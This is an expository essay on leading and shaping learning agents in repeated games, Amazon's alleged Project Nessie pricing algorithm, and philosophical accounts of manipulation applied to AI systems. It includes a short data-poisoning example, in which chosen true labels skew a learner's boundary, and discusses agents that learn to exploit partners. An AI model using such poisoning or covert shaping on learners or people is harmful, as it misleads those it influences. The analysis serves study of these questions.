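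A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other player does. Suppose the leader in the battle of the sexes always goes to its favourite event. Each time the follower goes elsewhere, it gets 0 when it could have had 1, which adds 1 to its regret. If it kept doing this in a fixed share of rounds, its regret per round would never fall below that share, so a no-regret learner must end up joining the leader in nearly every round. More generally, Hartline (2026) states in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that any reasonable learning algorithm that faces an unchanging leader will learn to best respond, and that both players then get their Stackelberg payoffs.

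Exponential weights, a classic no-regret method that Hartline reviews, shows how long this can take. The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε) raised to the power U/h, where U is the total reward the action would have earned so far, h is the highest possible payoff, and ε is the learning rate. In the stag hunt, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a leader who always hunts the stag, the learner starts by joining in half the time. After 100 rounds it joins with a probability of about 92%, and after 200 rounds more than 99%. The leader hunts alone in about 26 of the first 100 rounds, earning nothing in those rounds when it could have caught a hare. Its total reward overtakes what it would have earned from hares only after a little over 100 rounds.

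This leader never predicts an update, and its behaviour doesn't depend on how far the learner has got. That weakens the objection that shaping exploits a naive learner's blind spot. A learner that treats its partner as fixed isn't mistaken about a leader who repeats one strategy. What the learner still leaves out is that the leader chose the strategy to get this response. (Against some no-regret learners, a leader can earn more than its Stackelberg value by varying its play.)

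In repeated play, the leader's best strategy needs an adjustment if it leaves the follower indifferent, as it does in the bargain. A follower that expects 0.2 from either job has no regret even if it always goes elsewhere, and the leader then gets nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the leader give up a little to make the response it wants strictly better for the follower. If the leader keeps the point in 75% of rounds instead of 80%, the follower loses an average of 0.05 points for each round it spends elsewhere. By the bound in Hartline's review, a suitably tuned exponential-weights learner with two actions has an expected regret of at most about 1,665 points over a million rounds. It can therefore go elsewhere in at most about 33,000 rounds on average, and the leader earns an average of at least 0.72 points a round. With a smaller concession, the leader would keep more of each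 point, but the follower could go elsewhere more often.

### Leading without knowing the follower's payoffs

All of this assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. A leader with that knowledge can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, under mild conditions on the game. Zhang and colleagues credit this result to Deng and colleagues (2019) and ask what happens when the leader knows only its own payoffs.

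They proved that no method of leading then works against every no-regret learner. There are two games in which the leader's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner will keep the leader below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games, however long they play. This is true even if the leader knows that the learner has one of these two sets of payoffs.

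The bargain shows how a learner can do this. Suppose the follower's other job pays either 0.2 or 0.5, and the leader doesn't know which. To find out, the leader tries keeping the point 70% of the time. A follower whose other job pays 0.5 will leave. A follower whose other job pays 0.2 would do better to stay, but it can also leave and lose 0.1 a round. If the test is short compared with the whole game, that loss hardly affects the follower's average, so it still counts as a no-regret learner. The leader could run a longer test, but some other no-regret learner could stay away for all of that one too. A leader who never stopped testing would lose a fixed share of its rounds if the other job paid 0.5.

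Zhang and colleagues point out that the difficulty is in finding out the learner's payoffs, since in both of their games a leader who knew them could steer the learner. They also show that, in two cases, a leader with some knowledge of the learner's update rule can recover those payoffs.

In the first case, the learner has two actions, and each of its updates improves its payoff against the leader's last strategy. The direction of each update shows which action the learner prefers. In the bargain, the leader could start by keeping the point half the time. If the follower becomes more likely to stay, its other job is worth less than 0.5, and the leader can try 75% next. Each test halves the range of possible values, so ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of a point. It is an open question whether a similar search works when the learner has more than two actions.

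In the second case, the learner uses mirror ascent, which adjusts the probabilities of its actions step by step in the direction of higher reward. The leader knows the exact rule and step sizes. It plays each of its actions many times and infers the learner's payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. This works even if the learner adds random noise to its updates to hide its payoffs. The leader can't recover every payoff, but it learns enough to predict the learner's best responses.

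A more demanding standard of learning can also make a learner easier to lead. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Brown and colleagues that a leader can discover the payoffs of a no-adaptive-regret learner and steer it. Such a learner must keep its regret low over every stretch of the game, not just over the whole game, so it has less freedom to ignore the leader's tests.

These results all concern a follower that applies a learning rule without considering how the leader will use the information. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) studied two players who each choose a whole learning algorithm as a best response to the other's. When one player knows the game and the other has only partial information, some games have no equilibrium that gives the less informed player its Stackelberg value. Either the informed player's moves reveal too little, or the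 other player cannot use what they reveal, because the informed player would then switch to an algorithm that revealed less. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues conclude that earlier successes in learning to lead depended on at least one player not being fully rational.

A follower that is still discovering its own preferences is also harder to lead. In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024) studied pairs such as a recommender system and its user, where both learn from noisy rewards. In the worst case, at least one of the two falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by a constant amount per round. While the follower experiments, its responses can mislead the leader about which actions work. Donahue and colleagues propose that the leader start learning only after the follower has mostly settled.

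### Followers who feign other payoffs

A follower can influence a leader who learns from its responses. In the bargain, suppose the follower's other job pays 0.2, but the follower acts as if it paid 0.9 and leaves whenever it expects less than that from working together. A leader who trusts this behaviour will settle on keeping the point only 10% of the time. The follower then earns 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the leader earns 0.1 instead of 0.8. People do the same when they bargain by pretending to have a better offer elsewhere.

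Birmpas and colleagues showed that, by feigning payoffs, a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds. In the bargain, the maximin value is 0 because the follower can always leave, so the follower can take almost everything. If the follower knows the leader's payoffs, it can also quickly compute the best payoffs to feign, even in large games.

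The follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs at first. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved that the follower can find the best payoffs to feign by trying different ones and observing how the leader commits against each. The number of trials grows only moderately with the size of the game. Their model assumes that the leader takes each trial for a different follower, which is realistic on an online platform where one person can open many accounts. The leader can hardly ever detect the pretence, because the follower always acts consistently with the payoffs it is feigning. Even if the leader suspects pretence, it faces a problem that no known method solves efficiently in all cases.

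In Schelling's terms, this follower has become the leader, because it has committed to a way of responding and the nominal leader adapts to it. But feigning payoffs works by giving the other player a false belief about what the follower wants, whereas an open commitment works because the other player correctly learns what the leader will do. The case for calling feigned payoffs manipulation is therefore stronger, though the follower may never say anything untrue and only turns down offers it would have liked to accept.

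### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged in a section heading of its *Complaint* (2023) that Amazon had "manipulated" other online stores' pricing algorithms into raising prices. Seventeen states joined the complaint. The accusation concerns an algorithm code-named Project Nessie, which Amazon used until 2019.

According to the FTC, Amazon found in tests in the early 2010s that rivals often matched its prices when it raised them. It then built Nessie to predict, for each product, how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase. Where that was most likely, Amazon raised its price and kept it there if the other store followed. Rivals often took time to respond, which left Amazon temporarily more expensive than at least one of them. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered this risk worth taking if rivals followed at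 least 20% of the time.

On this account, Amazon accepted a loss at first to reach an outcome it preferred, like the leader in the stag hunt. The FTC estimates that Amazon made more than $1 billion in extra profit, including $334 million in 2018, even though it sold fewer units at the higher prices.

The FTC contrasts Nessie, which Amazon used to move first, with the company's usual pricing algorithm, which only followed rivals. The usual algorithm copied their price increases and cuts to the penny, so that a rival who cut prices would gain no customers and only earn less on each sale. That resembles tit-for-tat, with low prices as the punishment.

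Even if the allegations are true, they don't show that Amazon shaped anyone's learning. A rival's software could have matched Amazon's prices by a fixed rule. Amazon would then have predicted the software's response without changing how it would respond in future. The rivals may also have profited from higher prices. The FTC's complaint is that shoppers paid those higher prices, and a baseline that counts only the follower's payoff would miss that harm.

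Amazon disputes the FTC's account. Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents* quotes Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle as saying that the account "grossly mischaracterizes this tool". Amazon says Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and that the company scrapped it because it didn't work as intended. The FTC, however, quotes Amazon as having judged the project "an incredible success", and alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off when it expected public attention and on again afterwards. Insurance Journal (2023) also reports an allegation that in January 2022 an Amazon executive asked about using "old friend Nessie" again to raise profits.

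The court has not yet decided which account is right. Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's suit to proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, as Fortune (2024) reported. The trial, then due in October 2026, is now set for March 29, 2027, and Chun will decide the case without a jury, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. Both sides responded to each other's pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and their replies are due on December 23. The trial date could still change. Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep it, after a California judge called a January start for another trial against the company unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

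## What makes an influence manipulative

The FTC said Amazon "manipulated" rival pricing algorithms, a word that usually expresses disapproval. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation since the 1970s and still disagree about which influences count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried reasoning with her and failed, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or warn her that he will sulk. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation.

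Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. It sometimes involves deception, which means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a manipulator can also use the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

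Whether an influence is manipulation (the identification question) is separate from whether it is wrong (the evaluation question). Few philosophers merge the two by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood argues that moral debate goes better when a word like "manipulation" refers to facts that could support a verdict, rather than already containing the verdict. Game theorists call some learners "manipulable", but this technical term concerns only payoffs and doesn't settle either question.

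### Bypassing or undermining reason

On one common account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would be a clear example, because the message would make viewers want a drink without giving them anything to think about. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reason. When he makes her feel guilty, she still deliberates, and the guilt helps sway her.

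Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new. Dressing up for a job interview can impress an employer while giving hardly any evidence of what the applicant is like on other days. Few people would call either manipulation.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can leave the target's reason working perfectly well. He considers increasingly broad versions of the account and finds a counterexample to each:

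- **Manipulation bypasses reason.** A politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He needs their reason, because they have to infer that he is like them.
- **Manipulation interferes with reason.** A doctor does not want to give a scarce treatment to a patient of ninety. He tells her that 10% of patients die, when he could have said that 90% survive, and she turns it down. He has exploited a bias she already had, without disturbing her thinking.
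- **Manipulation stops reason from serving the person's own ends.** Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, shows him the best arguments against God's existence, and Jacques takes his own life. Given what he believed and valued, he reasoned correctly.
- **Manipulation leads people away from what they really have reason to do.** Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time and prepares by giving you only honest information and sound advice. They then have to leave the country before they can tell it. You were right to trust them, and right to follow the advice.

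The last example is the most relevant to learning agents, because a shaper does much the same thing when it cooperates early to exploit the learner later. On Gorin's account, manipulators care only about whether a reason works, so they will use a good one when it works best. If you found the plan in the adviser's diary, you would probably feel that they had been manipulating you all along, even though one could argue that the honest advice was only preparation for manipulation.

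According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators use a person's ability to reason in order to make it fall short. The person then fails to do what they have reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. It is hard to say which reasons count, because what makes sense given a person's beliefs may differ from what would be good for them.

### Hidden influence

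In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting their choice. One of their examples is a cafeteria that places healthy food at eye level to make customers choose it. They consider this plausibly manipulative, but think the benefits might justify it.

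The view that manipulation is hidden influence explains why people feel manipulated when they find out what someone has been doing to them. The standard objection is that a lot of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Klenk also argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt.

Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account when deciding what to do. Many guilt trips may be failed attempts at hidden influence, but this explanation doesn't fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything.

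### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulating someone to adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are the person's beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to move a lever away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. Iago does this in *Othello* when he uses insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him.

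On this account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which it moves someone, not on the method. In a story that Noggle retells, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this as manipulation because it gave Skinner a desire that he saw no reason for. But a therapist can use the same kind of conditioning to give patients desires that they do see reason for, and Noggle does not consider that manipulation. Among the philosophers' examples, the Skinner story comes closest to opponent shaping, because the students chose their responses to influence what he would learn.

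Pressure is the usual counterexample to the view that manipulating someone means trying to give them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. A husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked is manipulating her, even if he isn't trying to do either.

### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion in their history of informed consent (1986). In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but quite possible.

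Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most writers on manipulative pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation. Joel Rudinow adds that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a supposed weakness that will keep the person from resisting.

Noggle has more recently tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. On this view, pressure works through weakness of will, when people give in against their better judgement. That fits nagging well but the patient less well, since going along with a doctor one depends on may be a sensible choice.

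### Carelessness about reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators fail to choose their method for its ability to help the other person see reasons. To avoid manipulating someone, in Klenk's view, you must use a method that reveals reasons to them, and you must be disposed to choose a different one if it didn't.

Klenk's example is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. The arguments do reveal reasons, and the voters' conclusion is true, so it is hard to say she has tricked them. But she would have used any other method that won as many votes. The account also covers the husband and the cafeteria, since both choose whatever will get the result they want.

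Klenk first called this fault carelessness and now calls it indifference. Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the old name suggested manipulators are lazy, whereas many plan with great care.

Klenk's account is very broad. Under it, parents manipulate a small child when they just want the child to do something and don't explain why, and lovers and joking friends often manipulate each other. Klenk accepts this and says that much of it is harmless. The job applicant in a smart suit would presumably count as a manipulator too.

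Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest cases, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism connects those cases. The complaint that shapers treat learners as mechanisms uses the same metaphor. But a naive learner really is a mechanism, so saying that a shaper treats it as one may be less of a criticism.

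### Two cases under each account

We can compare the accounts by applying them to the same two cases. In the first, a shaper plays repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a naive learner. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates and never explains why. In the second, the leader in the bargain over a shared job announces that it will keep the point in 75% of rounds and binds itself to do so. The follower can compare the 0.25 points it expects from staying with the 0.2 it could earn elsewhere.

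| Account | Is the shaper manipulating? | Is the open leader manipulating? | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Whether the influence works through the target's own way of deciding |
| Undermining reason | Only if it will stop reciprocating | No | Whether what the target learns will stay true |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the learner's unawareness is enough | No | Whether the target can allow for the influencer's purpose |
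| Trickery | Only if it plans to stop reciprocating | No | Whether the influencer wants the target to get something wrong |
| Pressure | Yes, mildly | No, but a leader who threatens might be | Whether the influencer makes refusal costly |
| Carelessness | Yes | No, on Klenk's test | Whether the influencer would use a method that revealed no reasons |

If manipulation means bypassing the target's reasoning, shaping a naive learner isn't manipulation. The shaper affects the learner only through rewards, which the learner processes with its update rule, and a naive learner does no other reasoning. In a leader-follower game, the leader also relies on the target's reasoning, because it needs the follower to work out its best reply.

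**Undermining reason and trickery.** If the shaper keeps reciprocating, cooperation is the learner's best reply, and the learner has made no mistake. If the shaper plans to defect once the learner cooperates reliably, it is teaching a policy that will soon be bad for the learner. The agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues exploited their partners in this way towards the end of a series. The leader, by contrast, wants the follower to understand the terms correctly.

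**Hidden influence.** A naive learner can't consider why the shaper plays as it does. On the other hand, the shaper conceals nothing, and Susser and colleagues treat attempted concealment as central to manipulation. If the learner's unawareness were enough by itself, its partner's purpose would always be hidden, even when the partner was playing an ordinary game of tit-for-tat. (One way to choose between these readings is to ask whether the steering would survive disclosure.)

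**Pressure.** The shaper punishes defection by defecting in return. The leader in the bargain offers the follower slightly more than their other job does, and leaves that job unchanged. But a leader who commits to going straight in the game of chicken leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing, which is close to coercion. Openness doesn't remove the pressure, since a threat works only if the other player knows about it.

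**Carelessness.** The shaper's early cooperation would influence the learner just as well if the shaper were about to stop cooperating, so the shaper has no need to care whether the lesson is sound. The leader's announcement, by contrast, works only by showing the follower a real reason to stay, and the leader would do something else if the announcement didn't do that. Klenk also says manipulators never care about reasons for their own sake, which is true of this leader. But if that were enough for manipulation, every self-interested bargainer would be a manipulator.

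A shaper that announced its policy and kept to it would be a leader, and most of these disagreements would disappear. But a naive learner could not use the announcement, because its update rule responds only to the rewards it receives.

### Four axes for AI systems

Many of these accounts assume a manipulator with beliefs and intentions. Carroll and colleagues wanted to describe AI systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it. They draw on the philosophical accounts but propose four axes instead of a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

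A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. A diagram of causes and effects would show a path from the system's action, through the person's behaviour, to the reward. A system with a long horizon has more opportunities to gain reward this way. A recommender can't addict a user with one video, but it might with many. M-FOS gives a shaper the same kind of incentive by rewarding it for its results over many episodes. The open leader also has an incentive, because its reward depends on the follower's response.

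A system can have an incentive without acting on it, so Carroll and colleagues also require intent. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. LOLA clearly meets this condition, because its shaping term is a calculation of this kind. M-FOS does no such calculation, but Carroll and colleagues also discuss testing whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If we retrained an M-FOS agent against a co-player that never learned, the agent would gain nothing by making sacrifices to change that co-player, so we would expect it to stop making them.

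Intent is hardest to settle for agents like those of Weis and colleagues, which learned to shape others although nobody designed them to. Noggle's 1996 account doesn't easily apply to them, because it requires the manipulator to have a view of what the other agent ought to believe or want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to respond to such cases. We could drop the intent requirement, deny that the agent manipulates, or say that it does so only in a looser sense. We could also apply Klenk's account directly to the agent, or look at whether its designers took enough care to prevent manipulation.

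The third axis, covertness, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. That division is too simple for the bargain, where a follower might resent getting only a quarter of the points but stay anyway. Nobody has coerced it, because it could take its other job.

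The remaining axis is harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires choosing a baseline for what would otherwise have happened. In the stag hunt, a leader who commits to hunting the stag does not harm the follower under any obvious baseline.

A definition that required all four would cover a shaper that learned to exploit a naive learner, if a learner that can't consider its partner's purpose counts as unaware. It would exclude the open leader and any shaper whose steering left the learner better off, although many philosophers think you can manipulate someone for their own good.

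### When manipulation is wrong

Hardly any philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. Most people would want him to do it. We might say that the manipulation still counts against his action but the lives saved outweigh it, or that there is a presumption against manipulation, which a situation like this cancels completely. If Irving could also get the answer honestly, the first view implies that he ought to prefer the honest way, while the second gives him no moral reason to.

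Marcia Baron combines these ideas. She holds that some situations cancel the presumption that manipulation is wrong, and that manipulation otherwise always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. The encyclopedia gives misdirection in games and sports as an example of manipulation that may not be wrong at all.

Defenders of shaping would do better to argue that it could be both manipulation and fair play than to deny that it is manipulation. A footballer who feints is trying to give an opponent a false belief, and people consider this fair play. But footballers know that feints are part of the sport and have agreed to play it. A shop's pricing program and a shopper's buying agent may be playing a game only in the mathematical sense, and the shopper may not have agreed to such tactics.

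Philosophers also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Many say that it undermines a person's autonomy or treats a person as a thing. These explanations don't apply directly to the naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, as some of those learners consist of five probabilities. Any complaint would have to come from a person the learner represents. That person could point to the harm they suffered, or appeal to Sophie Gibert's view that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right, such as a right not to be defrauded.

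### Ordinary incentives

An employer who offers double pay on Sundays changes what the staff do by changing their payoffs. A tit-for-tat player does something similar by rewarding cooperation. Hardly anyone would call the employer manipulative, so changing someone's payoffs can't be manipulative in itself.

But changing someone's payoffs doesn't rule manipulation out either. Irving also changes Tonya's payoffs when he threatens to withdraw his friendship. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses Rudinow's example of a man, Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. When the admitting officer refuses, Smith climbs a water tower. The police talk him down and recommend that the clinic admit him, and it does. Smith has misled the police about his state of mind. He had told the admitting officer exactly what he would do, so he hasn't misled the officer, but he has left the officer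 with no real alternative.

Noggle calls Smith's treatment of the police psychological manipulation and his treatment of the officer situational manipulation. In his 1996 paper, he had hesitated to call the situational kind manipulation, and compared it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. An open leader's influence is situational, because it changes the follower's situation and lets the follower respond. A shaper's influence seems to be both situational and psychological, because it changes only the payoffs of the learner's moves, but does so to change the learner's policy. With a naive learner, the two kinds of influence are the same, since only payoffs will change its policy.

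The employer adds a new option without making the old ones worse, whereas Irving takes away something Tonya already had. By that standard, a shaper's reciprocation is part incentive and part threat. The mix depends on what the learner could otherwise have expected, which again depends on the baseline.

The employer also states the terms and pays for each shift. Suppose instead that the employer pays double for Sunday shifts until the staff are in the habit of working them, then stops paying double without telling them, knowing they will take weeks to notice. The staff did receive the extra pay, but the employer used it to create a habit that would continue after the extra pay ended. A shaper that stops reciprocating does the same to a naive learner, which keeps cooperating until enough bad results have changed its policy.

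### Teaching and data poisoning

Teachers choose what their pupils experience in order to change what they learn. Data-poisoning attackers do the same when they plant chosen examples in the data a model will learn from. If θ(D) is the parameters a learner reaches after training on the examples D, both the teacher and the attacker choose D to bring θ(D) close to a target.

A teacher and an attacker can use similar methods. Suppose a learner has to find the boundary between "low" and "high" numbers, which is really 50. It places the boundary halfway between the largest number labelled low and the smallest labelled high. A teacher who knows this can show it that 49 is low and 51 is high, and it will place the boundary at exactly 50. An attacker can show it that 10 is low and 51 is high. Both labels are true here too, but the learner places the boundary at 30.5 and gets every number from 31 to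 49 wrong.

Neither the teacher nor the attacker has bypassed the learner's way of learning, lied to it or put pressure on it. Both have kept quiet about why they chose their examples. On Noggle's account, they differ in their aims, because the teacher wants the learner to be right and the attacker wants it to be wrong. They also differ on Klenk's account, because the teacher chose 49 and 51 for showing where the boundary is, and would have chosen other numbers if these didn't show it.

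Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. Such a program has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. They add that people can consent to this kind of influence. A student who asks for help with maths agrees to the purpose of the exercises without needing to know why each one comes next.

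A shaper picks experiences that will lead the learner to a policy that benefits the shaper, whether or not it also benefits the learner, so its aim differs from both the teacher's and the attacker's. In the stag hunt, it would teach the same lesson as a teacher who wanted the learner to do well, but in the prisoner's dilemma it may teach the learner to cooperate and then exploit that cooperation. The attacker's victim is learning about a boundary that stays at 50 whatever the attacker does, but the learner in a repeated game is learning how the shaper behaves, so the shaper's later moves determine whether the lesson was true.

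## The game-theoretic definition of a manipulable learner

Game theorists have a definition of manipulability based only on payoffs, not on aims, beliefs or reasons. In Hartline's review, a learning algorithm is manipulable if, in some game, a leader can earn more than its Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't shrink to zero as the game goes on. No fixed strategy can earn more than that value, so a leader can sustain a gain beyond it only by varying its play to take advantage of how the learner changes.

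In this technical sense, "manipulable" describes an algorithm rather than a leader's actions. A single game is enough to make an algorithm manipulable, even if nobody ever plays that game against it.

### Regret, swap regret and running totals

Whether an algorithm is technically manipulable depends on which kind of regret it keeps low. Ordinary regret compares a learner with the best single action. Swap regret compares it with the best replacement rule, such as "wherever I played rock, play paper instead". The rule can have a different replacement for each action.

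Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The opponent plays rock for 50 rounds and then paper for 50. The learner plays rock in the first half, which gives 50 ties, and scissors in the second half, which gives 50 wins. Playing paper throughout would also have earned 50 points, and the other two actions would have earned less, so the learner's regret is zero. But if it had played paper every time it played rock, it would have won those rounds too and earned 100 points, so its swap regret is 50, or half a point a round.

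A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the other player does. "Always play paper" is a replacement rule, so a learner with no swap regret has no ordinary regret either. But a learner with no ordinary regret can still have swap regret, as the example shows.

Many standard algorithms keep ordinary regret low by tracking each action's total payoff. An algorithm is mean-based, as exponential weights is, if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. For example, with a tolerance of 1% in a game of 10,000 rounds, the learner has at most a 1% chance per round of playing any given action that is more than 100 points behind. Since the totals go back to the start of the game, the learner may keep avoiding an action with a bad early record long after it has become the best choice.

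### Up, then Down

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, devised a game in which a leader can exploit this. Hartline's version has these payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, *e* | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Here *e* is a small positive number, say 0.1. The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, which earns the leader 2 points. But the learner's best response to Down is Mid, and then the leader loses 2 points.

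Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability *p*. The learner expects 1.1*p* − 1 from Left, 1 − 2*p* from Mid and 0 from Right. If *p* is below 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the leader gets −2. If *p* is between 1/2 and 10/11, the learner plays Right and the leader gets 2 − 4*p*, which is at most 0. If *p* is above 10/11, the learner plays Left and the leader gets 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

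Now suppose that the leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest total so far. (A real mean-based learner shifts its probabilities more gradually, which makes little difference in a long game.) The last three columns show what each action would have earned the learner by the end of each stage if it had played that action from the start:

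| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader earns | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The leader averages 0.9 points a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. With a smaller *e* and a longer game, its average approaches 1.

The learner earns 50 points in the first half, loses them over the next 50 rounds, and gets 0 from then on. No single action played in every round would have earned it more than its final total of 0, so it has no ordinary regret. But playing Mid would have earned it 1 point in each of the last 450 rounds, and its swap regret is 450.

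The first half of the schedule works mainly by lowering Mid's total. Mid loses a point in each of those rounds and takes the whole second half to recover. The leader's extra points come entirely from the order of the moves. A leader who tossed a fair coin every round would also play Up and Down equally often, but would earn 0 at best, because Mid and Right would then stay level.

The leader can fix this schedule in advance, without observing what the learner does. Deng and colleagues proved that the same schedule works against every mean-based algorithm, so the leader doesn't need to know which one the learner uses. They represent the learner's totals as a point on a map with a region for each action. Each of the leader's moves shifts the point, and the leader looks for the most profitable route.

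Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) that no efficient method can get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best route's payoff in every game, unless P equals NP (unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). This holds even if the leader knows the learner's exact rule. But a leader can gain without finding the best route, and the route in Deng and colleagues' game has only two steps.

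### Why a no-swap-regret learner escapes

The same schedule fails against a no-swap-regret learner. When this learner switches from Left to Right, it starts a separate record of the rounds in which it plays Right. The leader plays Down in all of those rounds, so the record soon shows that Mid would have been better. The learner then switches to Mid, and the leader loses 2 points a round for as long as it keeps playing Down.

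A standard construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, which Hartline reviews, produces such a learner from any no-regret algorithm. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. The copy for Right handles the rounds in which the learner plays Right, and it learns which action would have been best in them. In each round, the learner sets its probabilities so that it is as likely to consult each copy as to play that copy's action. If every copy has low regret, the learner as a whole has low swap regret.

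Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can lastingly beat its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner. The proof sorts the rounds by what the learner played:

1. Take all the rounds in which the learner played Right, and work out how often the leader played each of its own actions in them.
2. Right must be very nearly a best response to that mix. Otherwise the learner could have earned noticeably more by replacing Right in those rounds, and it would have swap regret.
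3. A leader who committed to that mix from the start would therefore get Right, or something just as good for the learner, in response. By definition, no such commitment can earn the leader more than its Stackelberg value.
4. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner played Left or Mid. The leader's average is therefore at most about its Stackelberg value in every group of rounds, and so over the whole game.

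The argument fails at the second step against the mean-based learner, because Right is not a best response to a leader who always plays Down.

Low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to construct, for any algorithm that fails to keep its swap regret low, a game in which a leader playing against it can lastingly earn more than the leader's Stackelberg value. So in ordinary two-player games, the no-swap-regret algorithms are exactly the ones that aren't manipulable in the technical sense.

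A learner with no ordinary regret is also safe in some games, including any game in which the learner has only two actions. The only replacement rules are then "always play the first", "always play the second" and "exchange them", and the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the regrets for the other two. Chicken, the stag hunt and the bargain over a shared job are examples.

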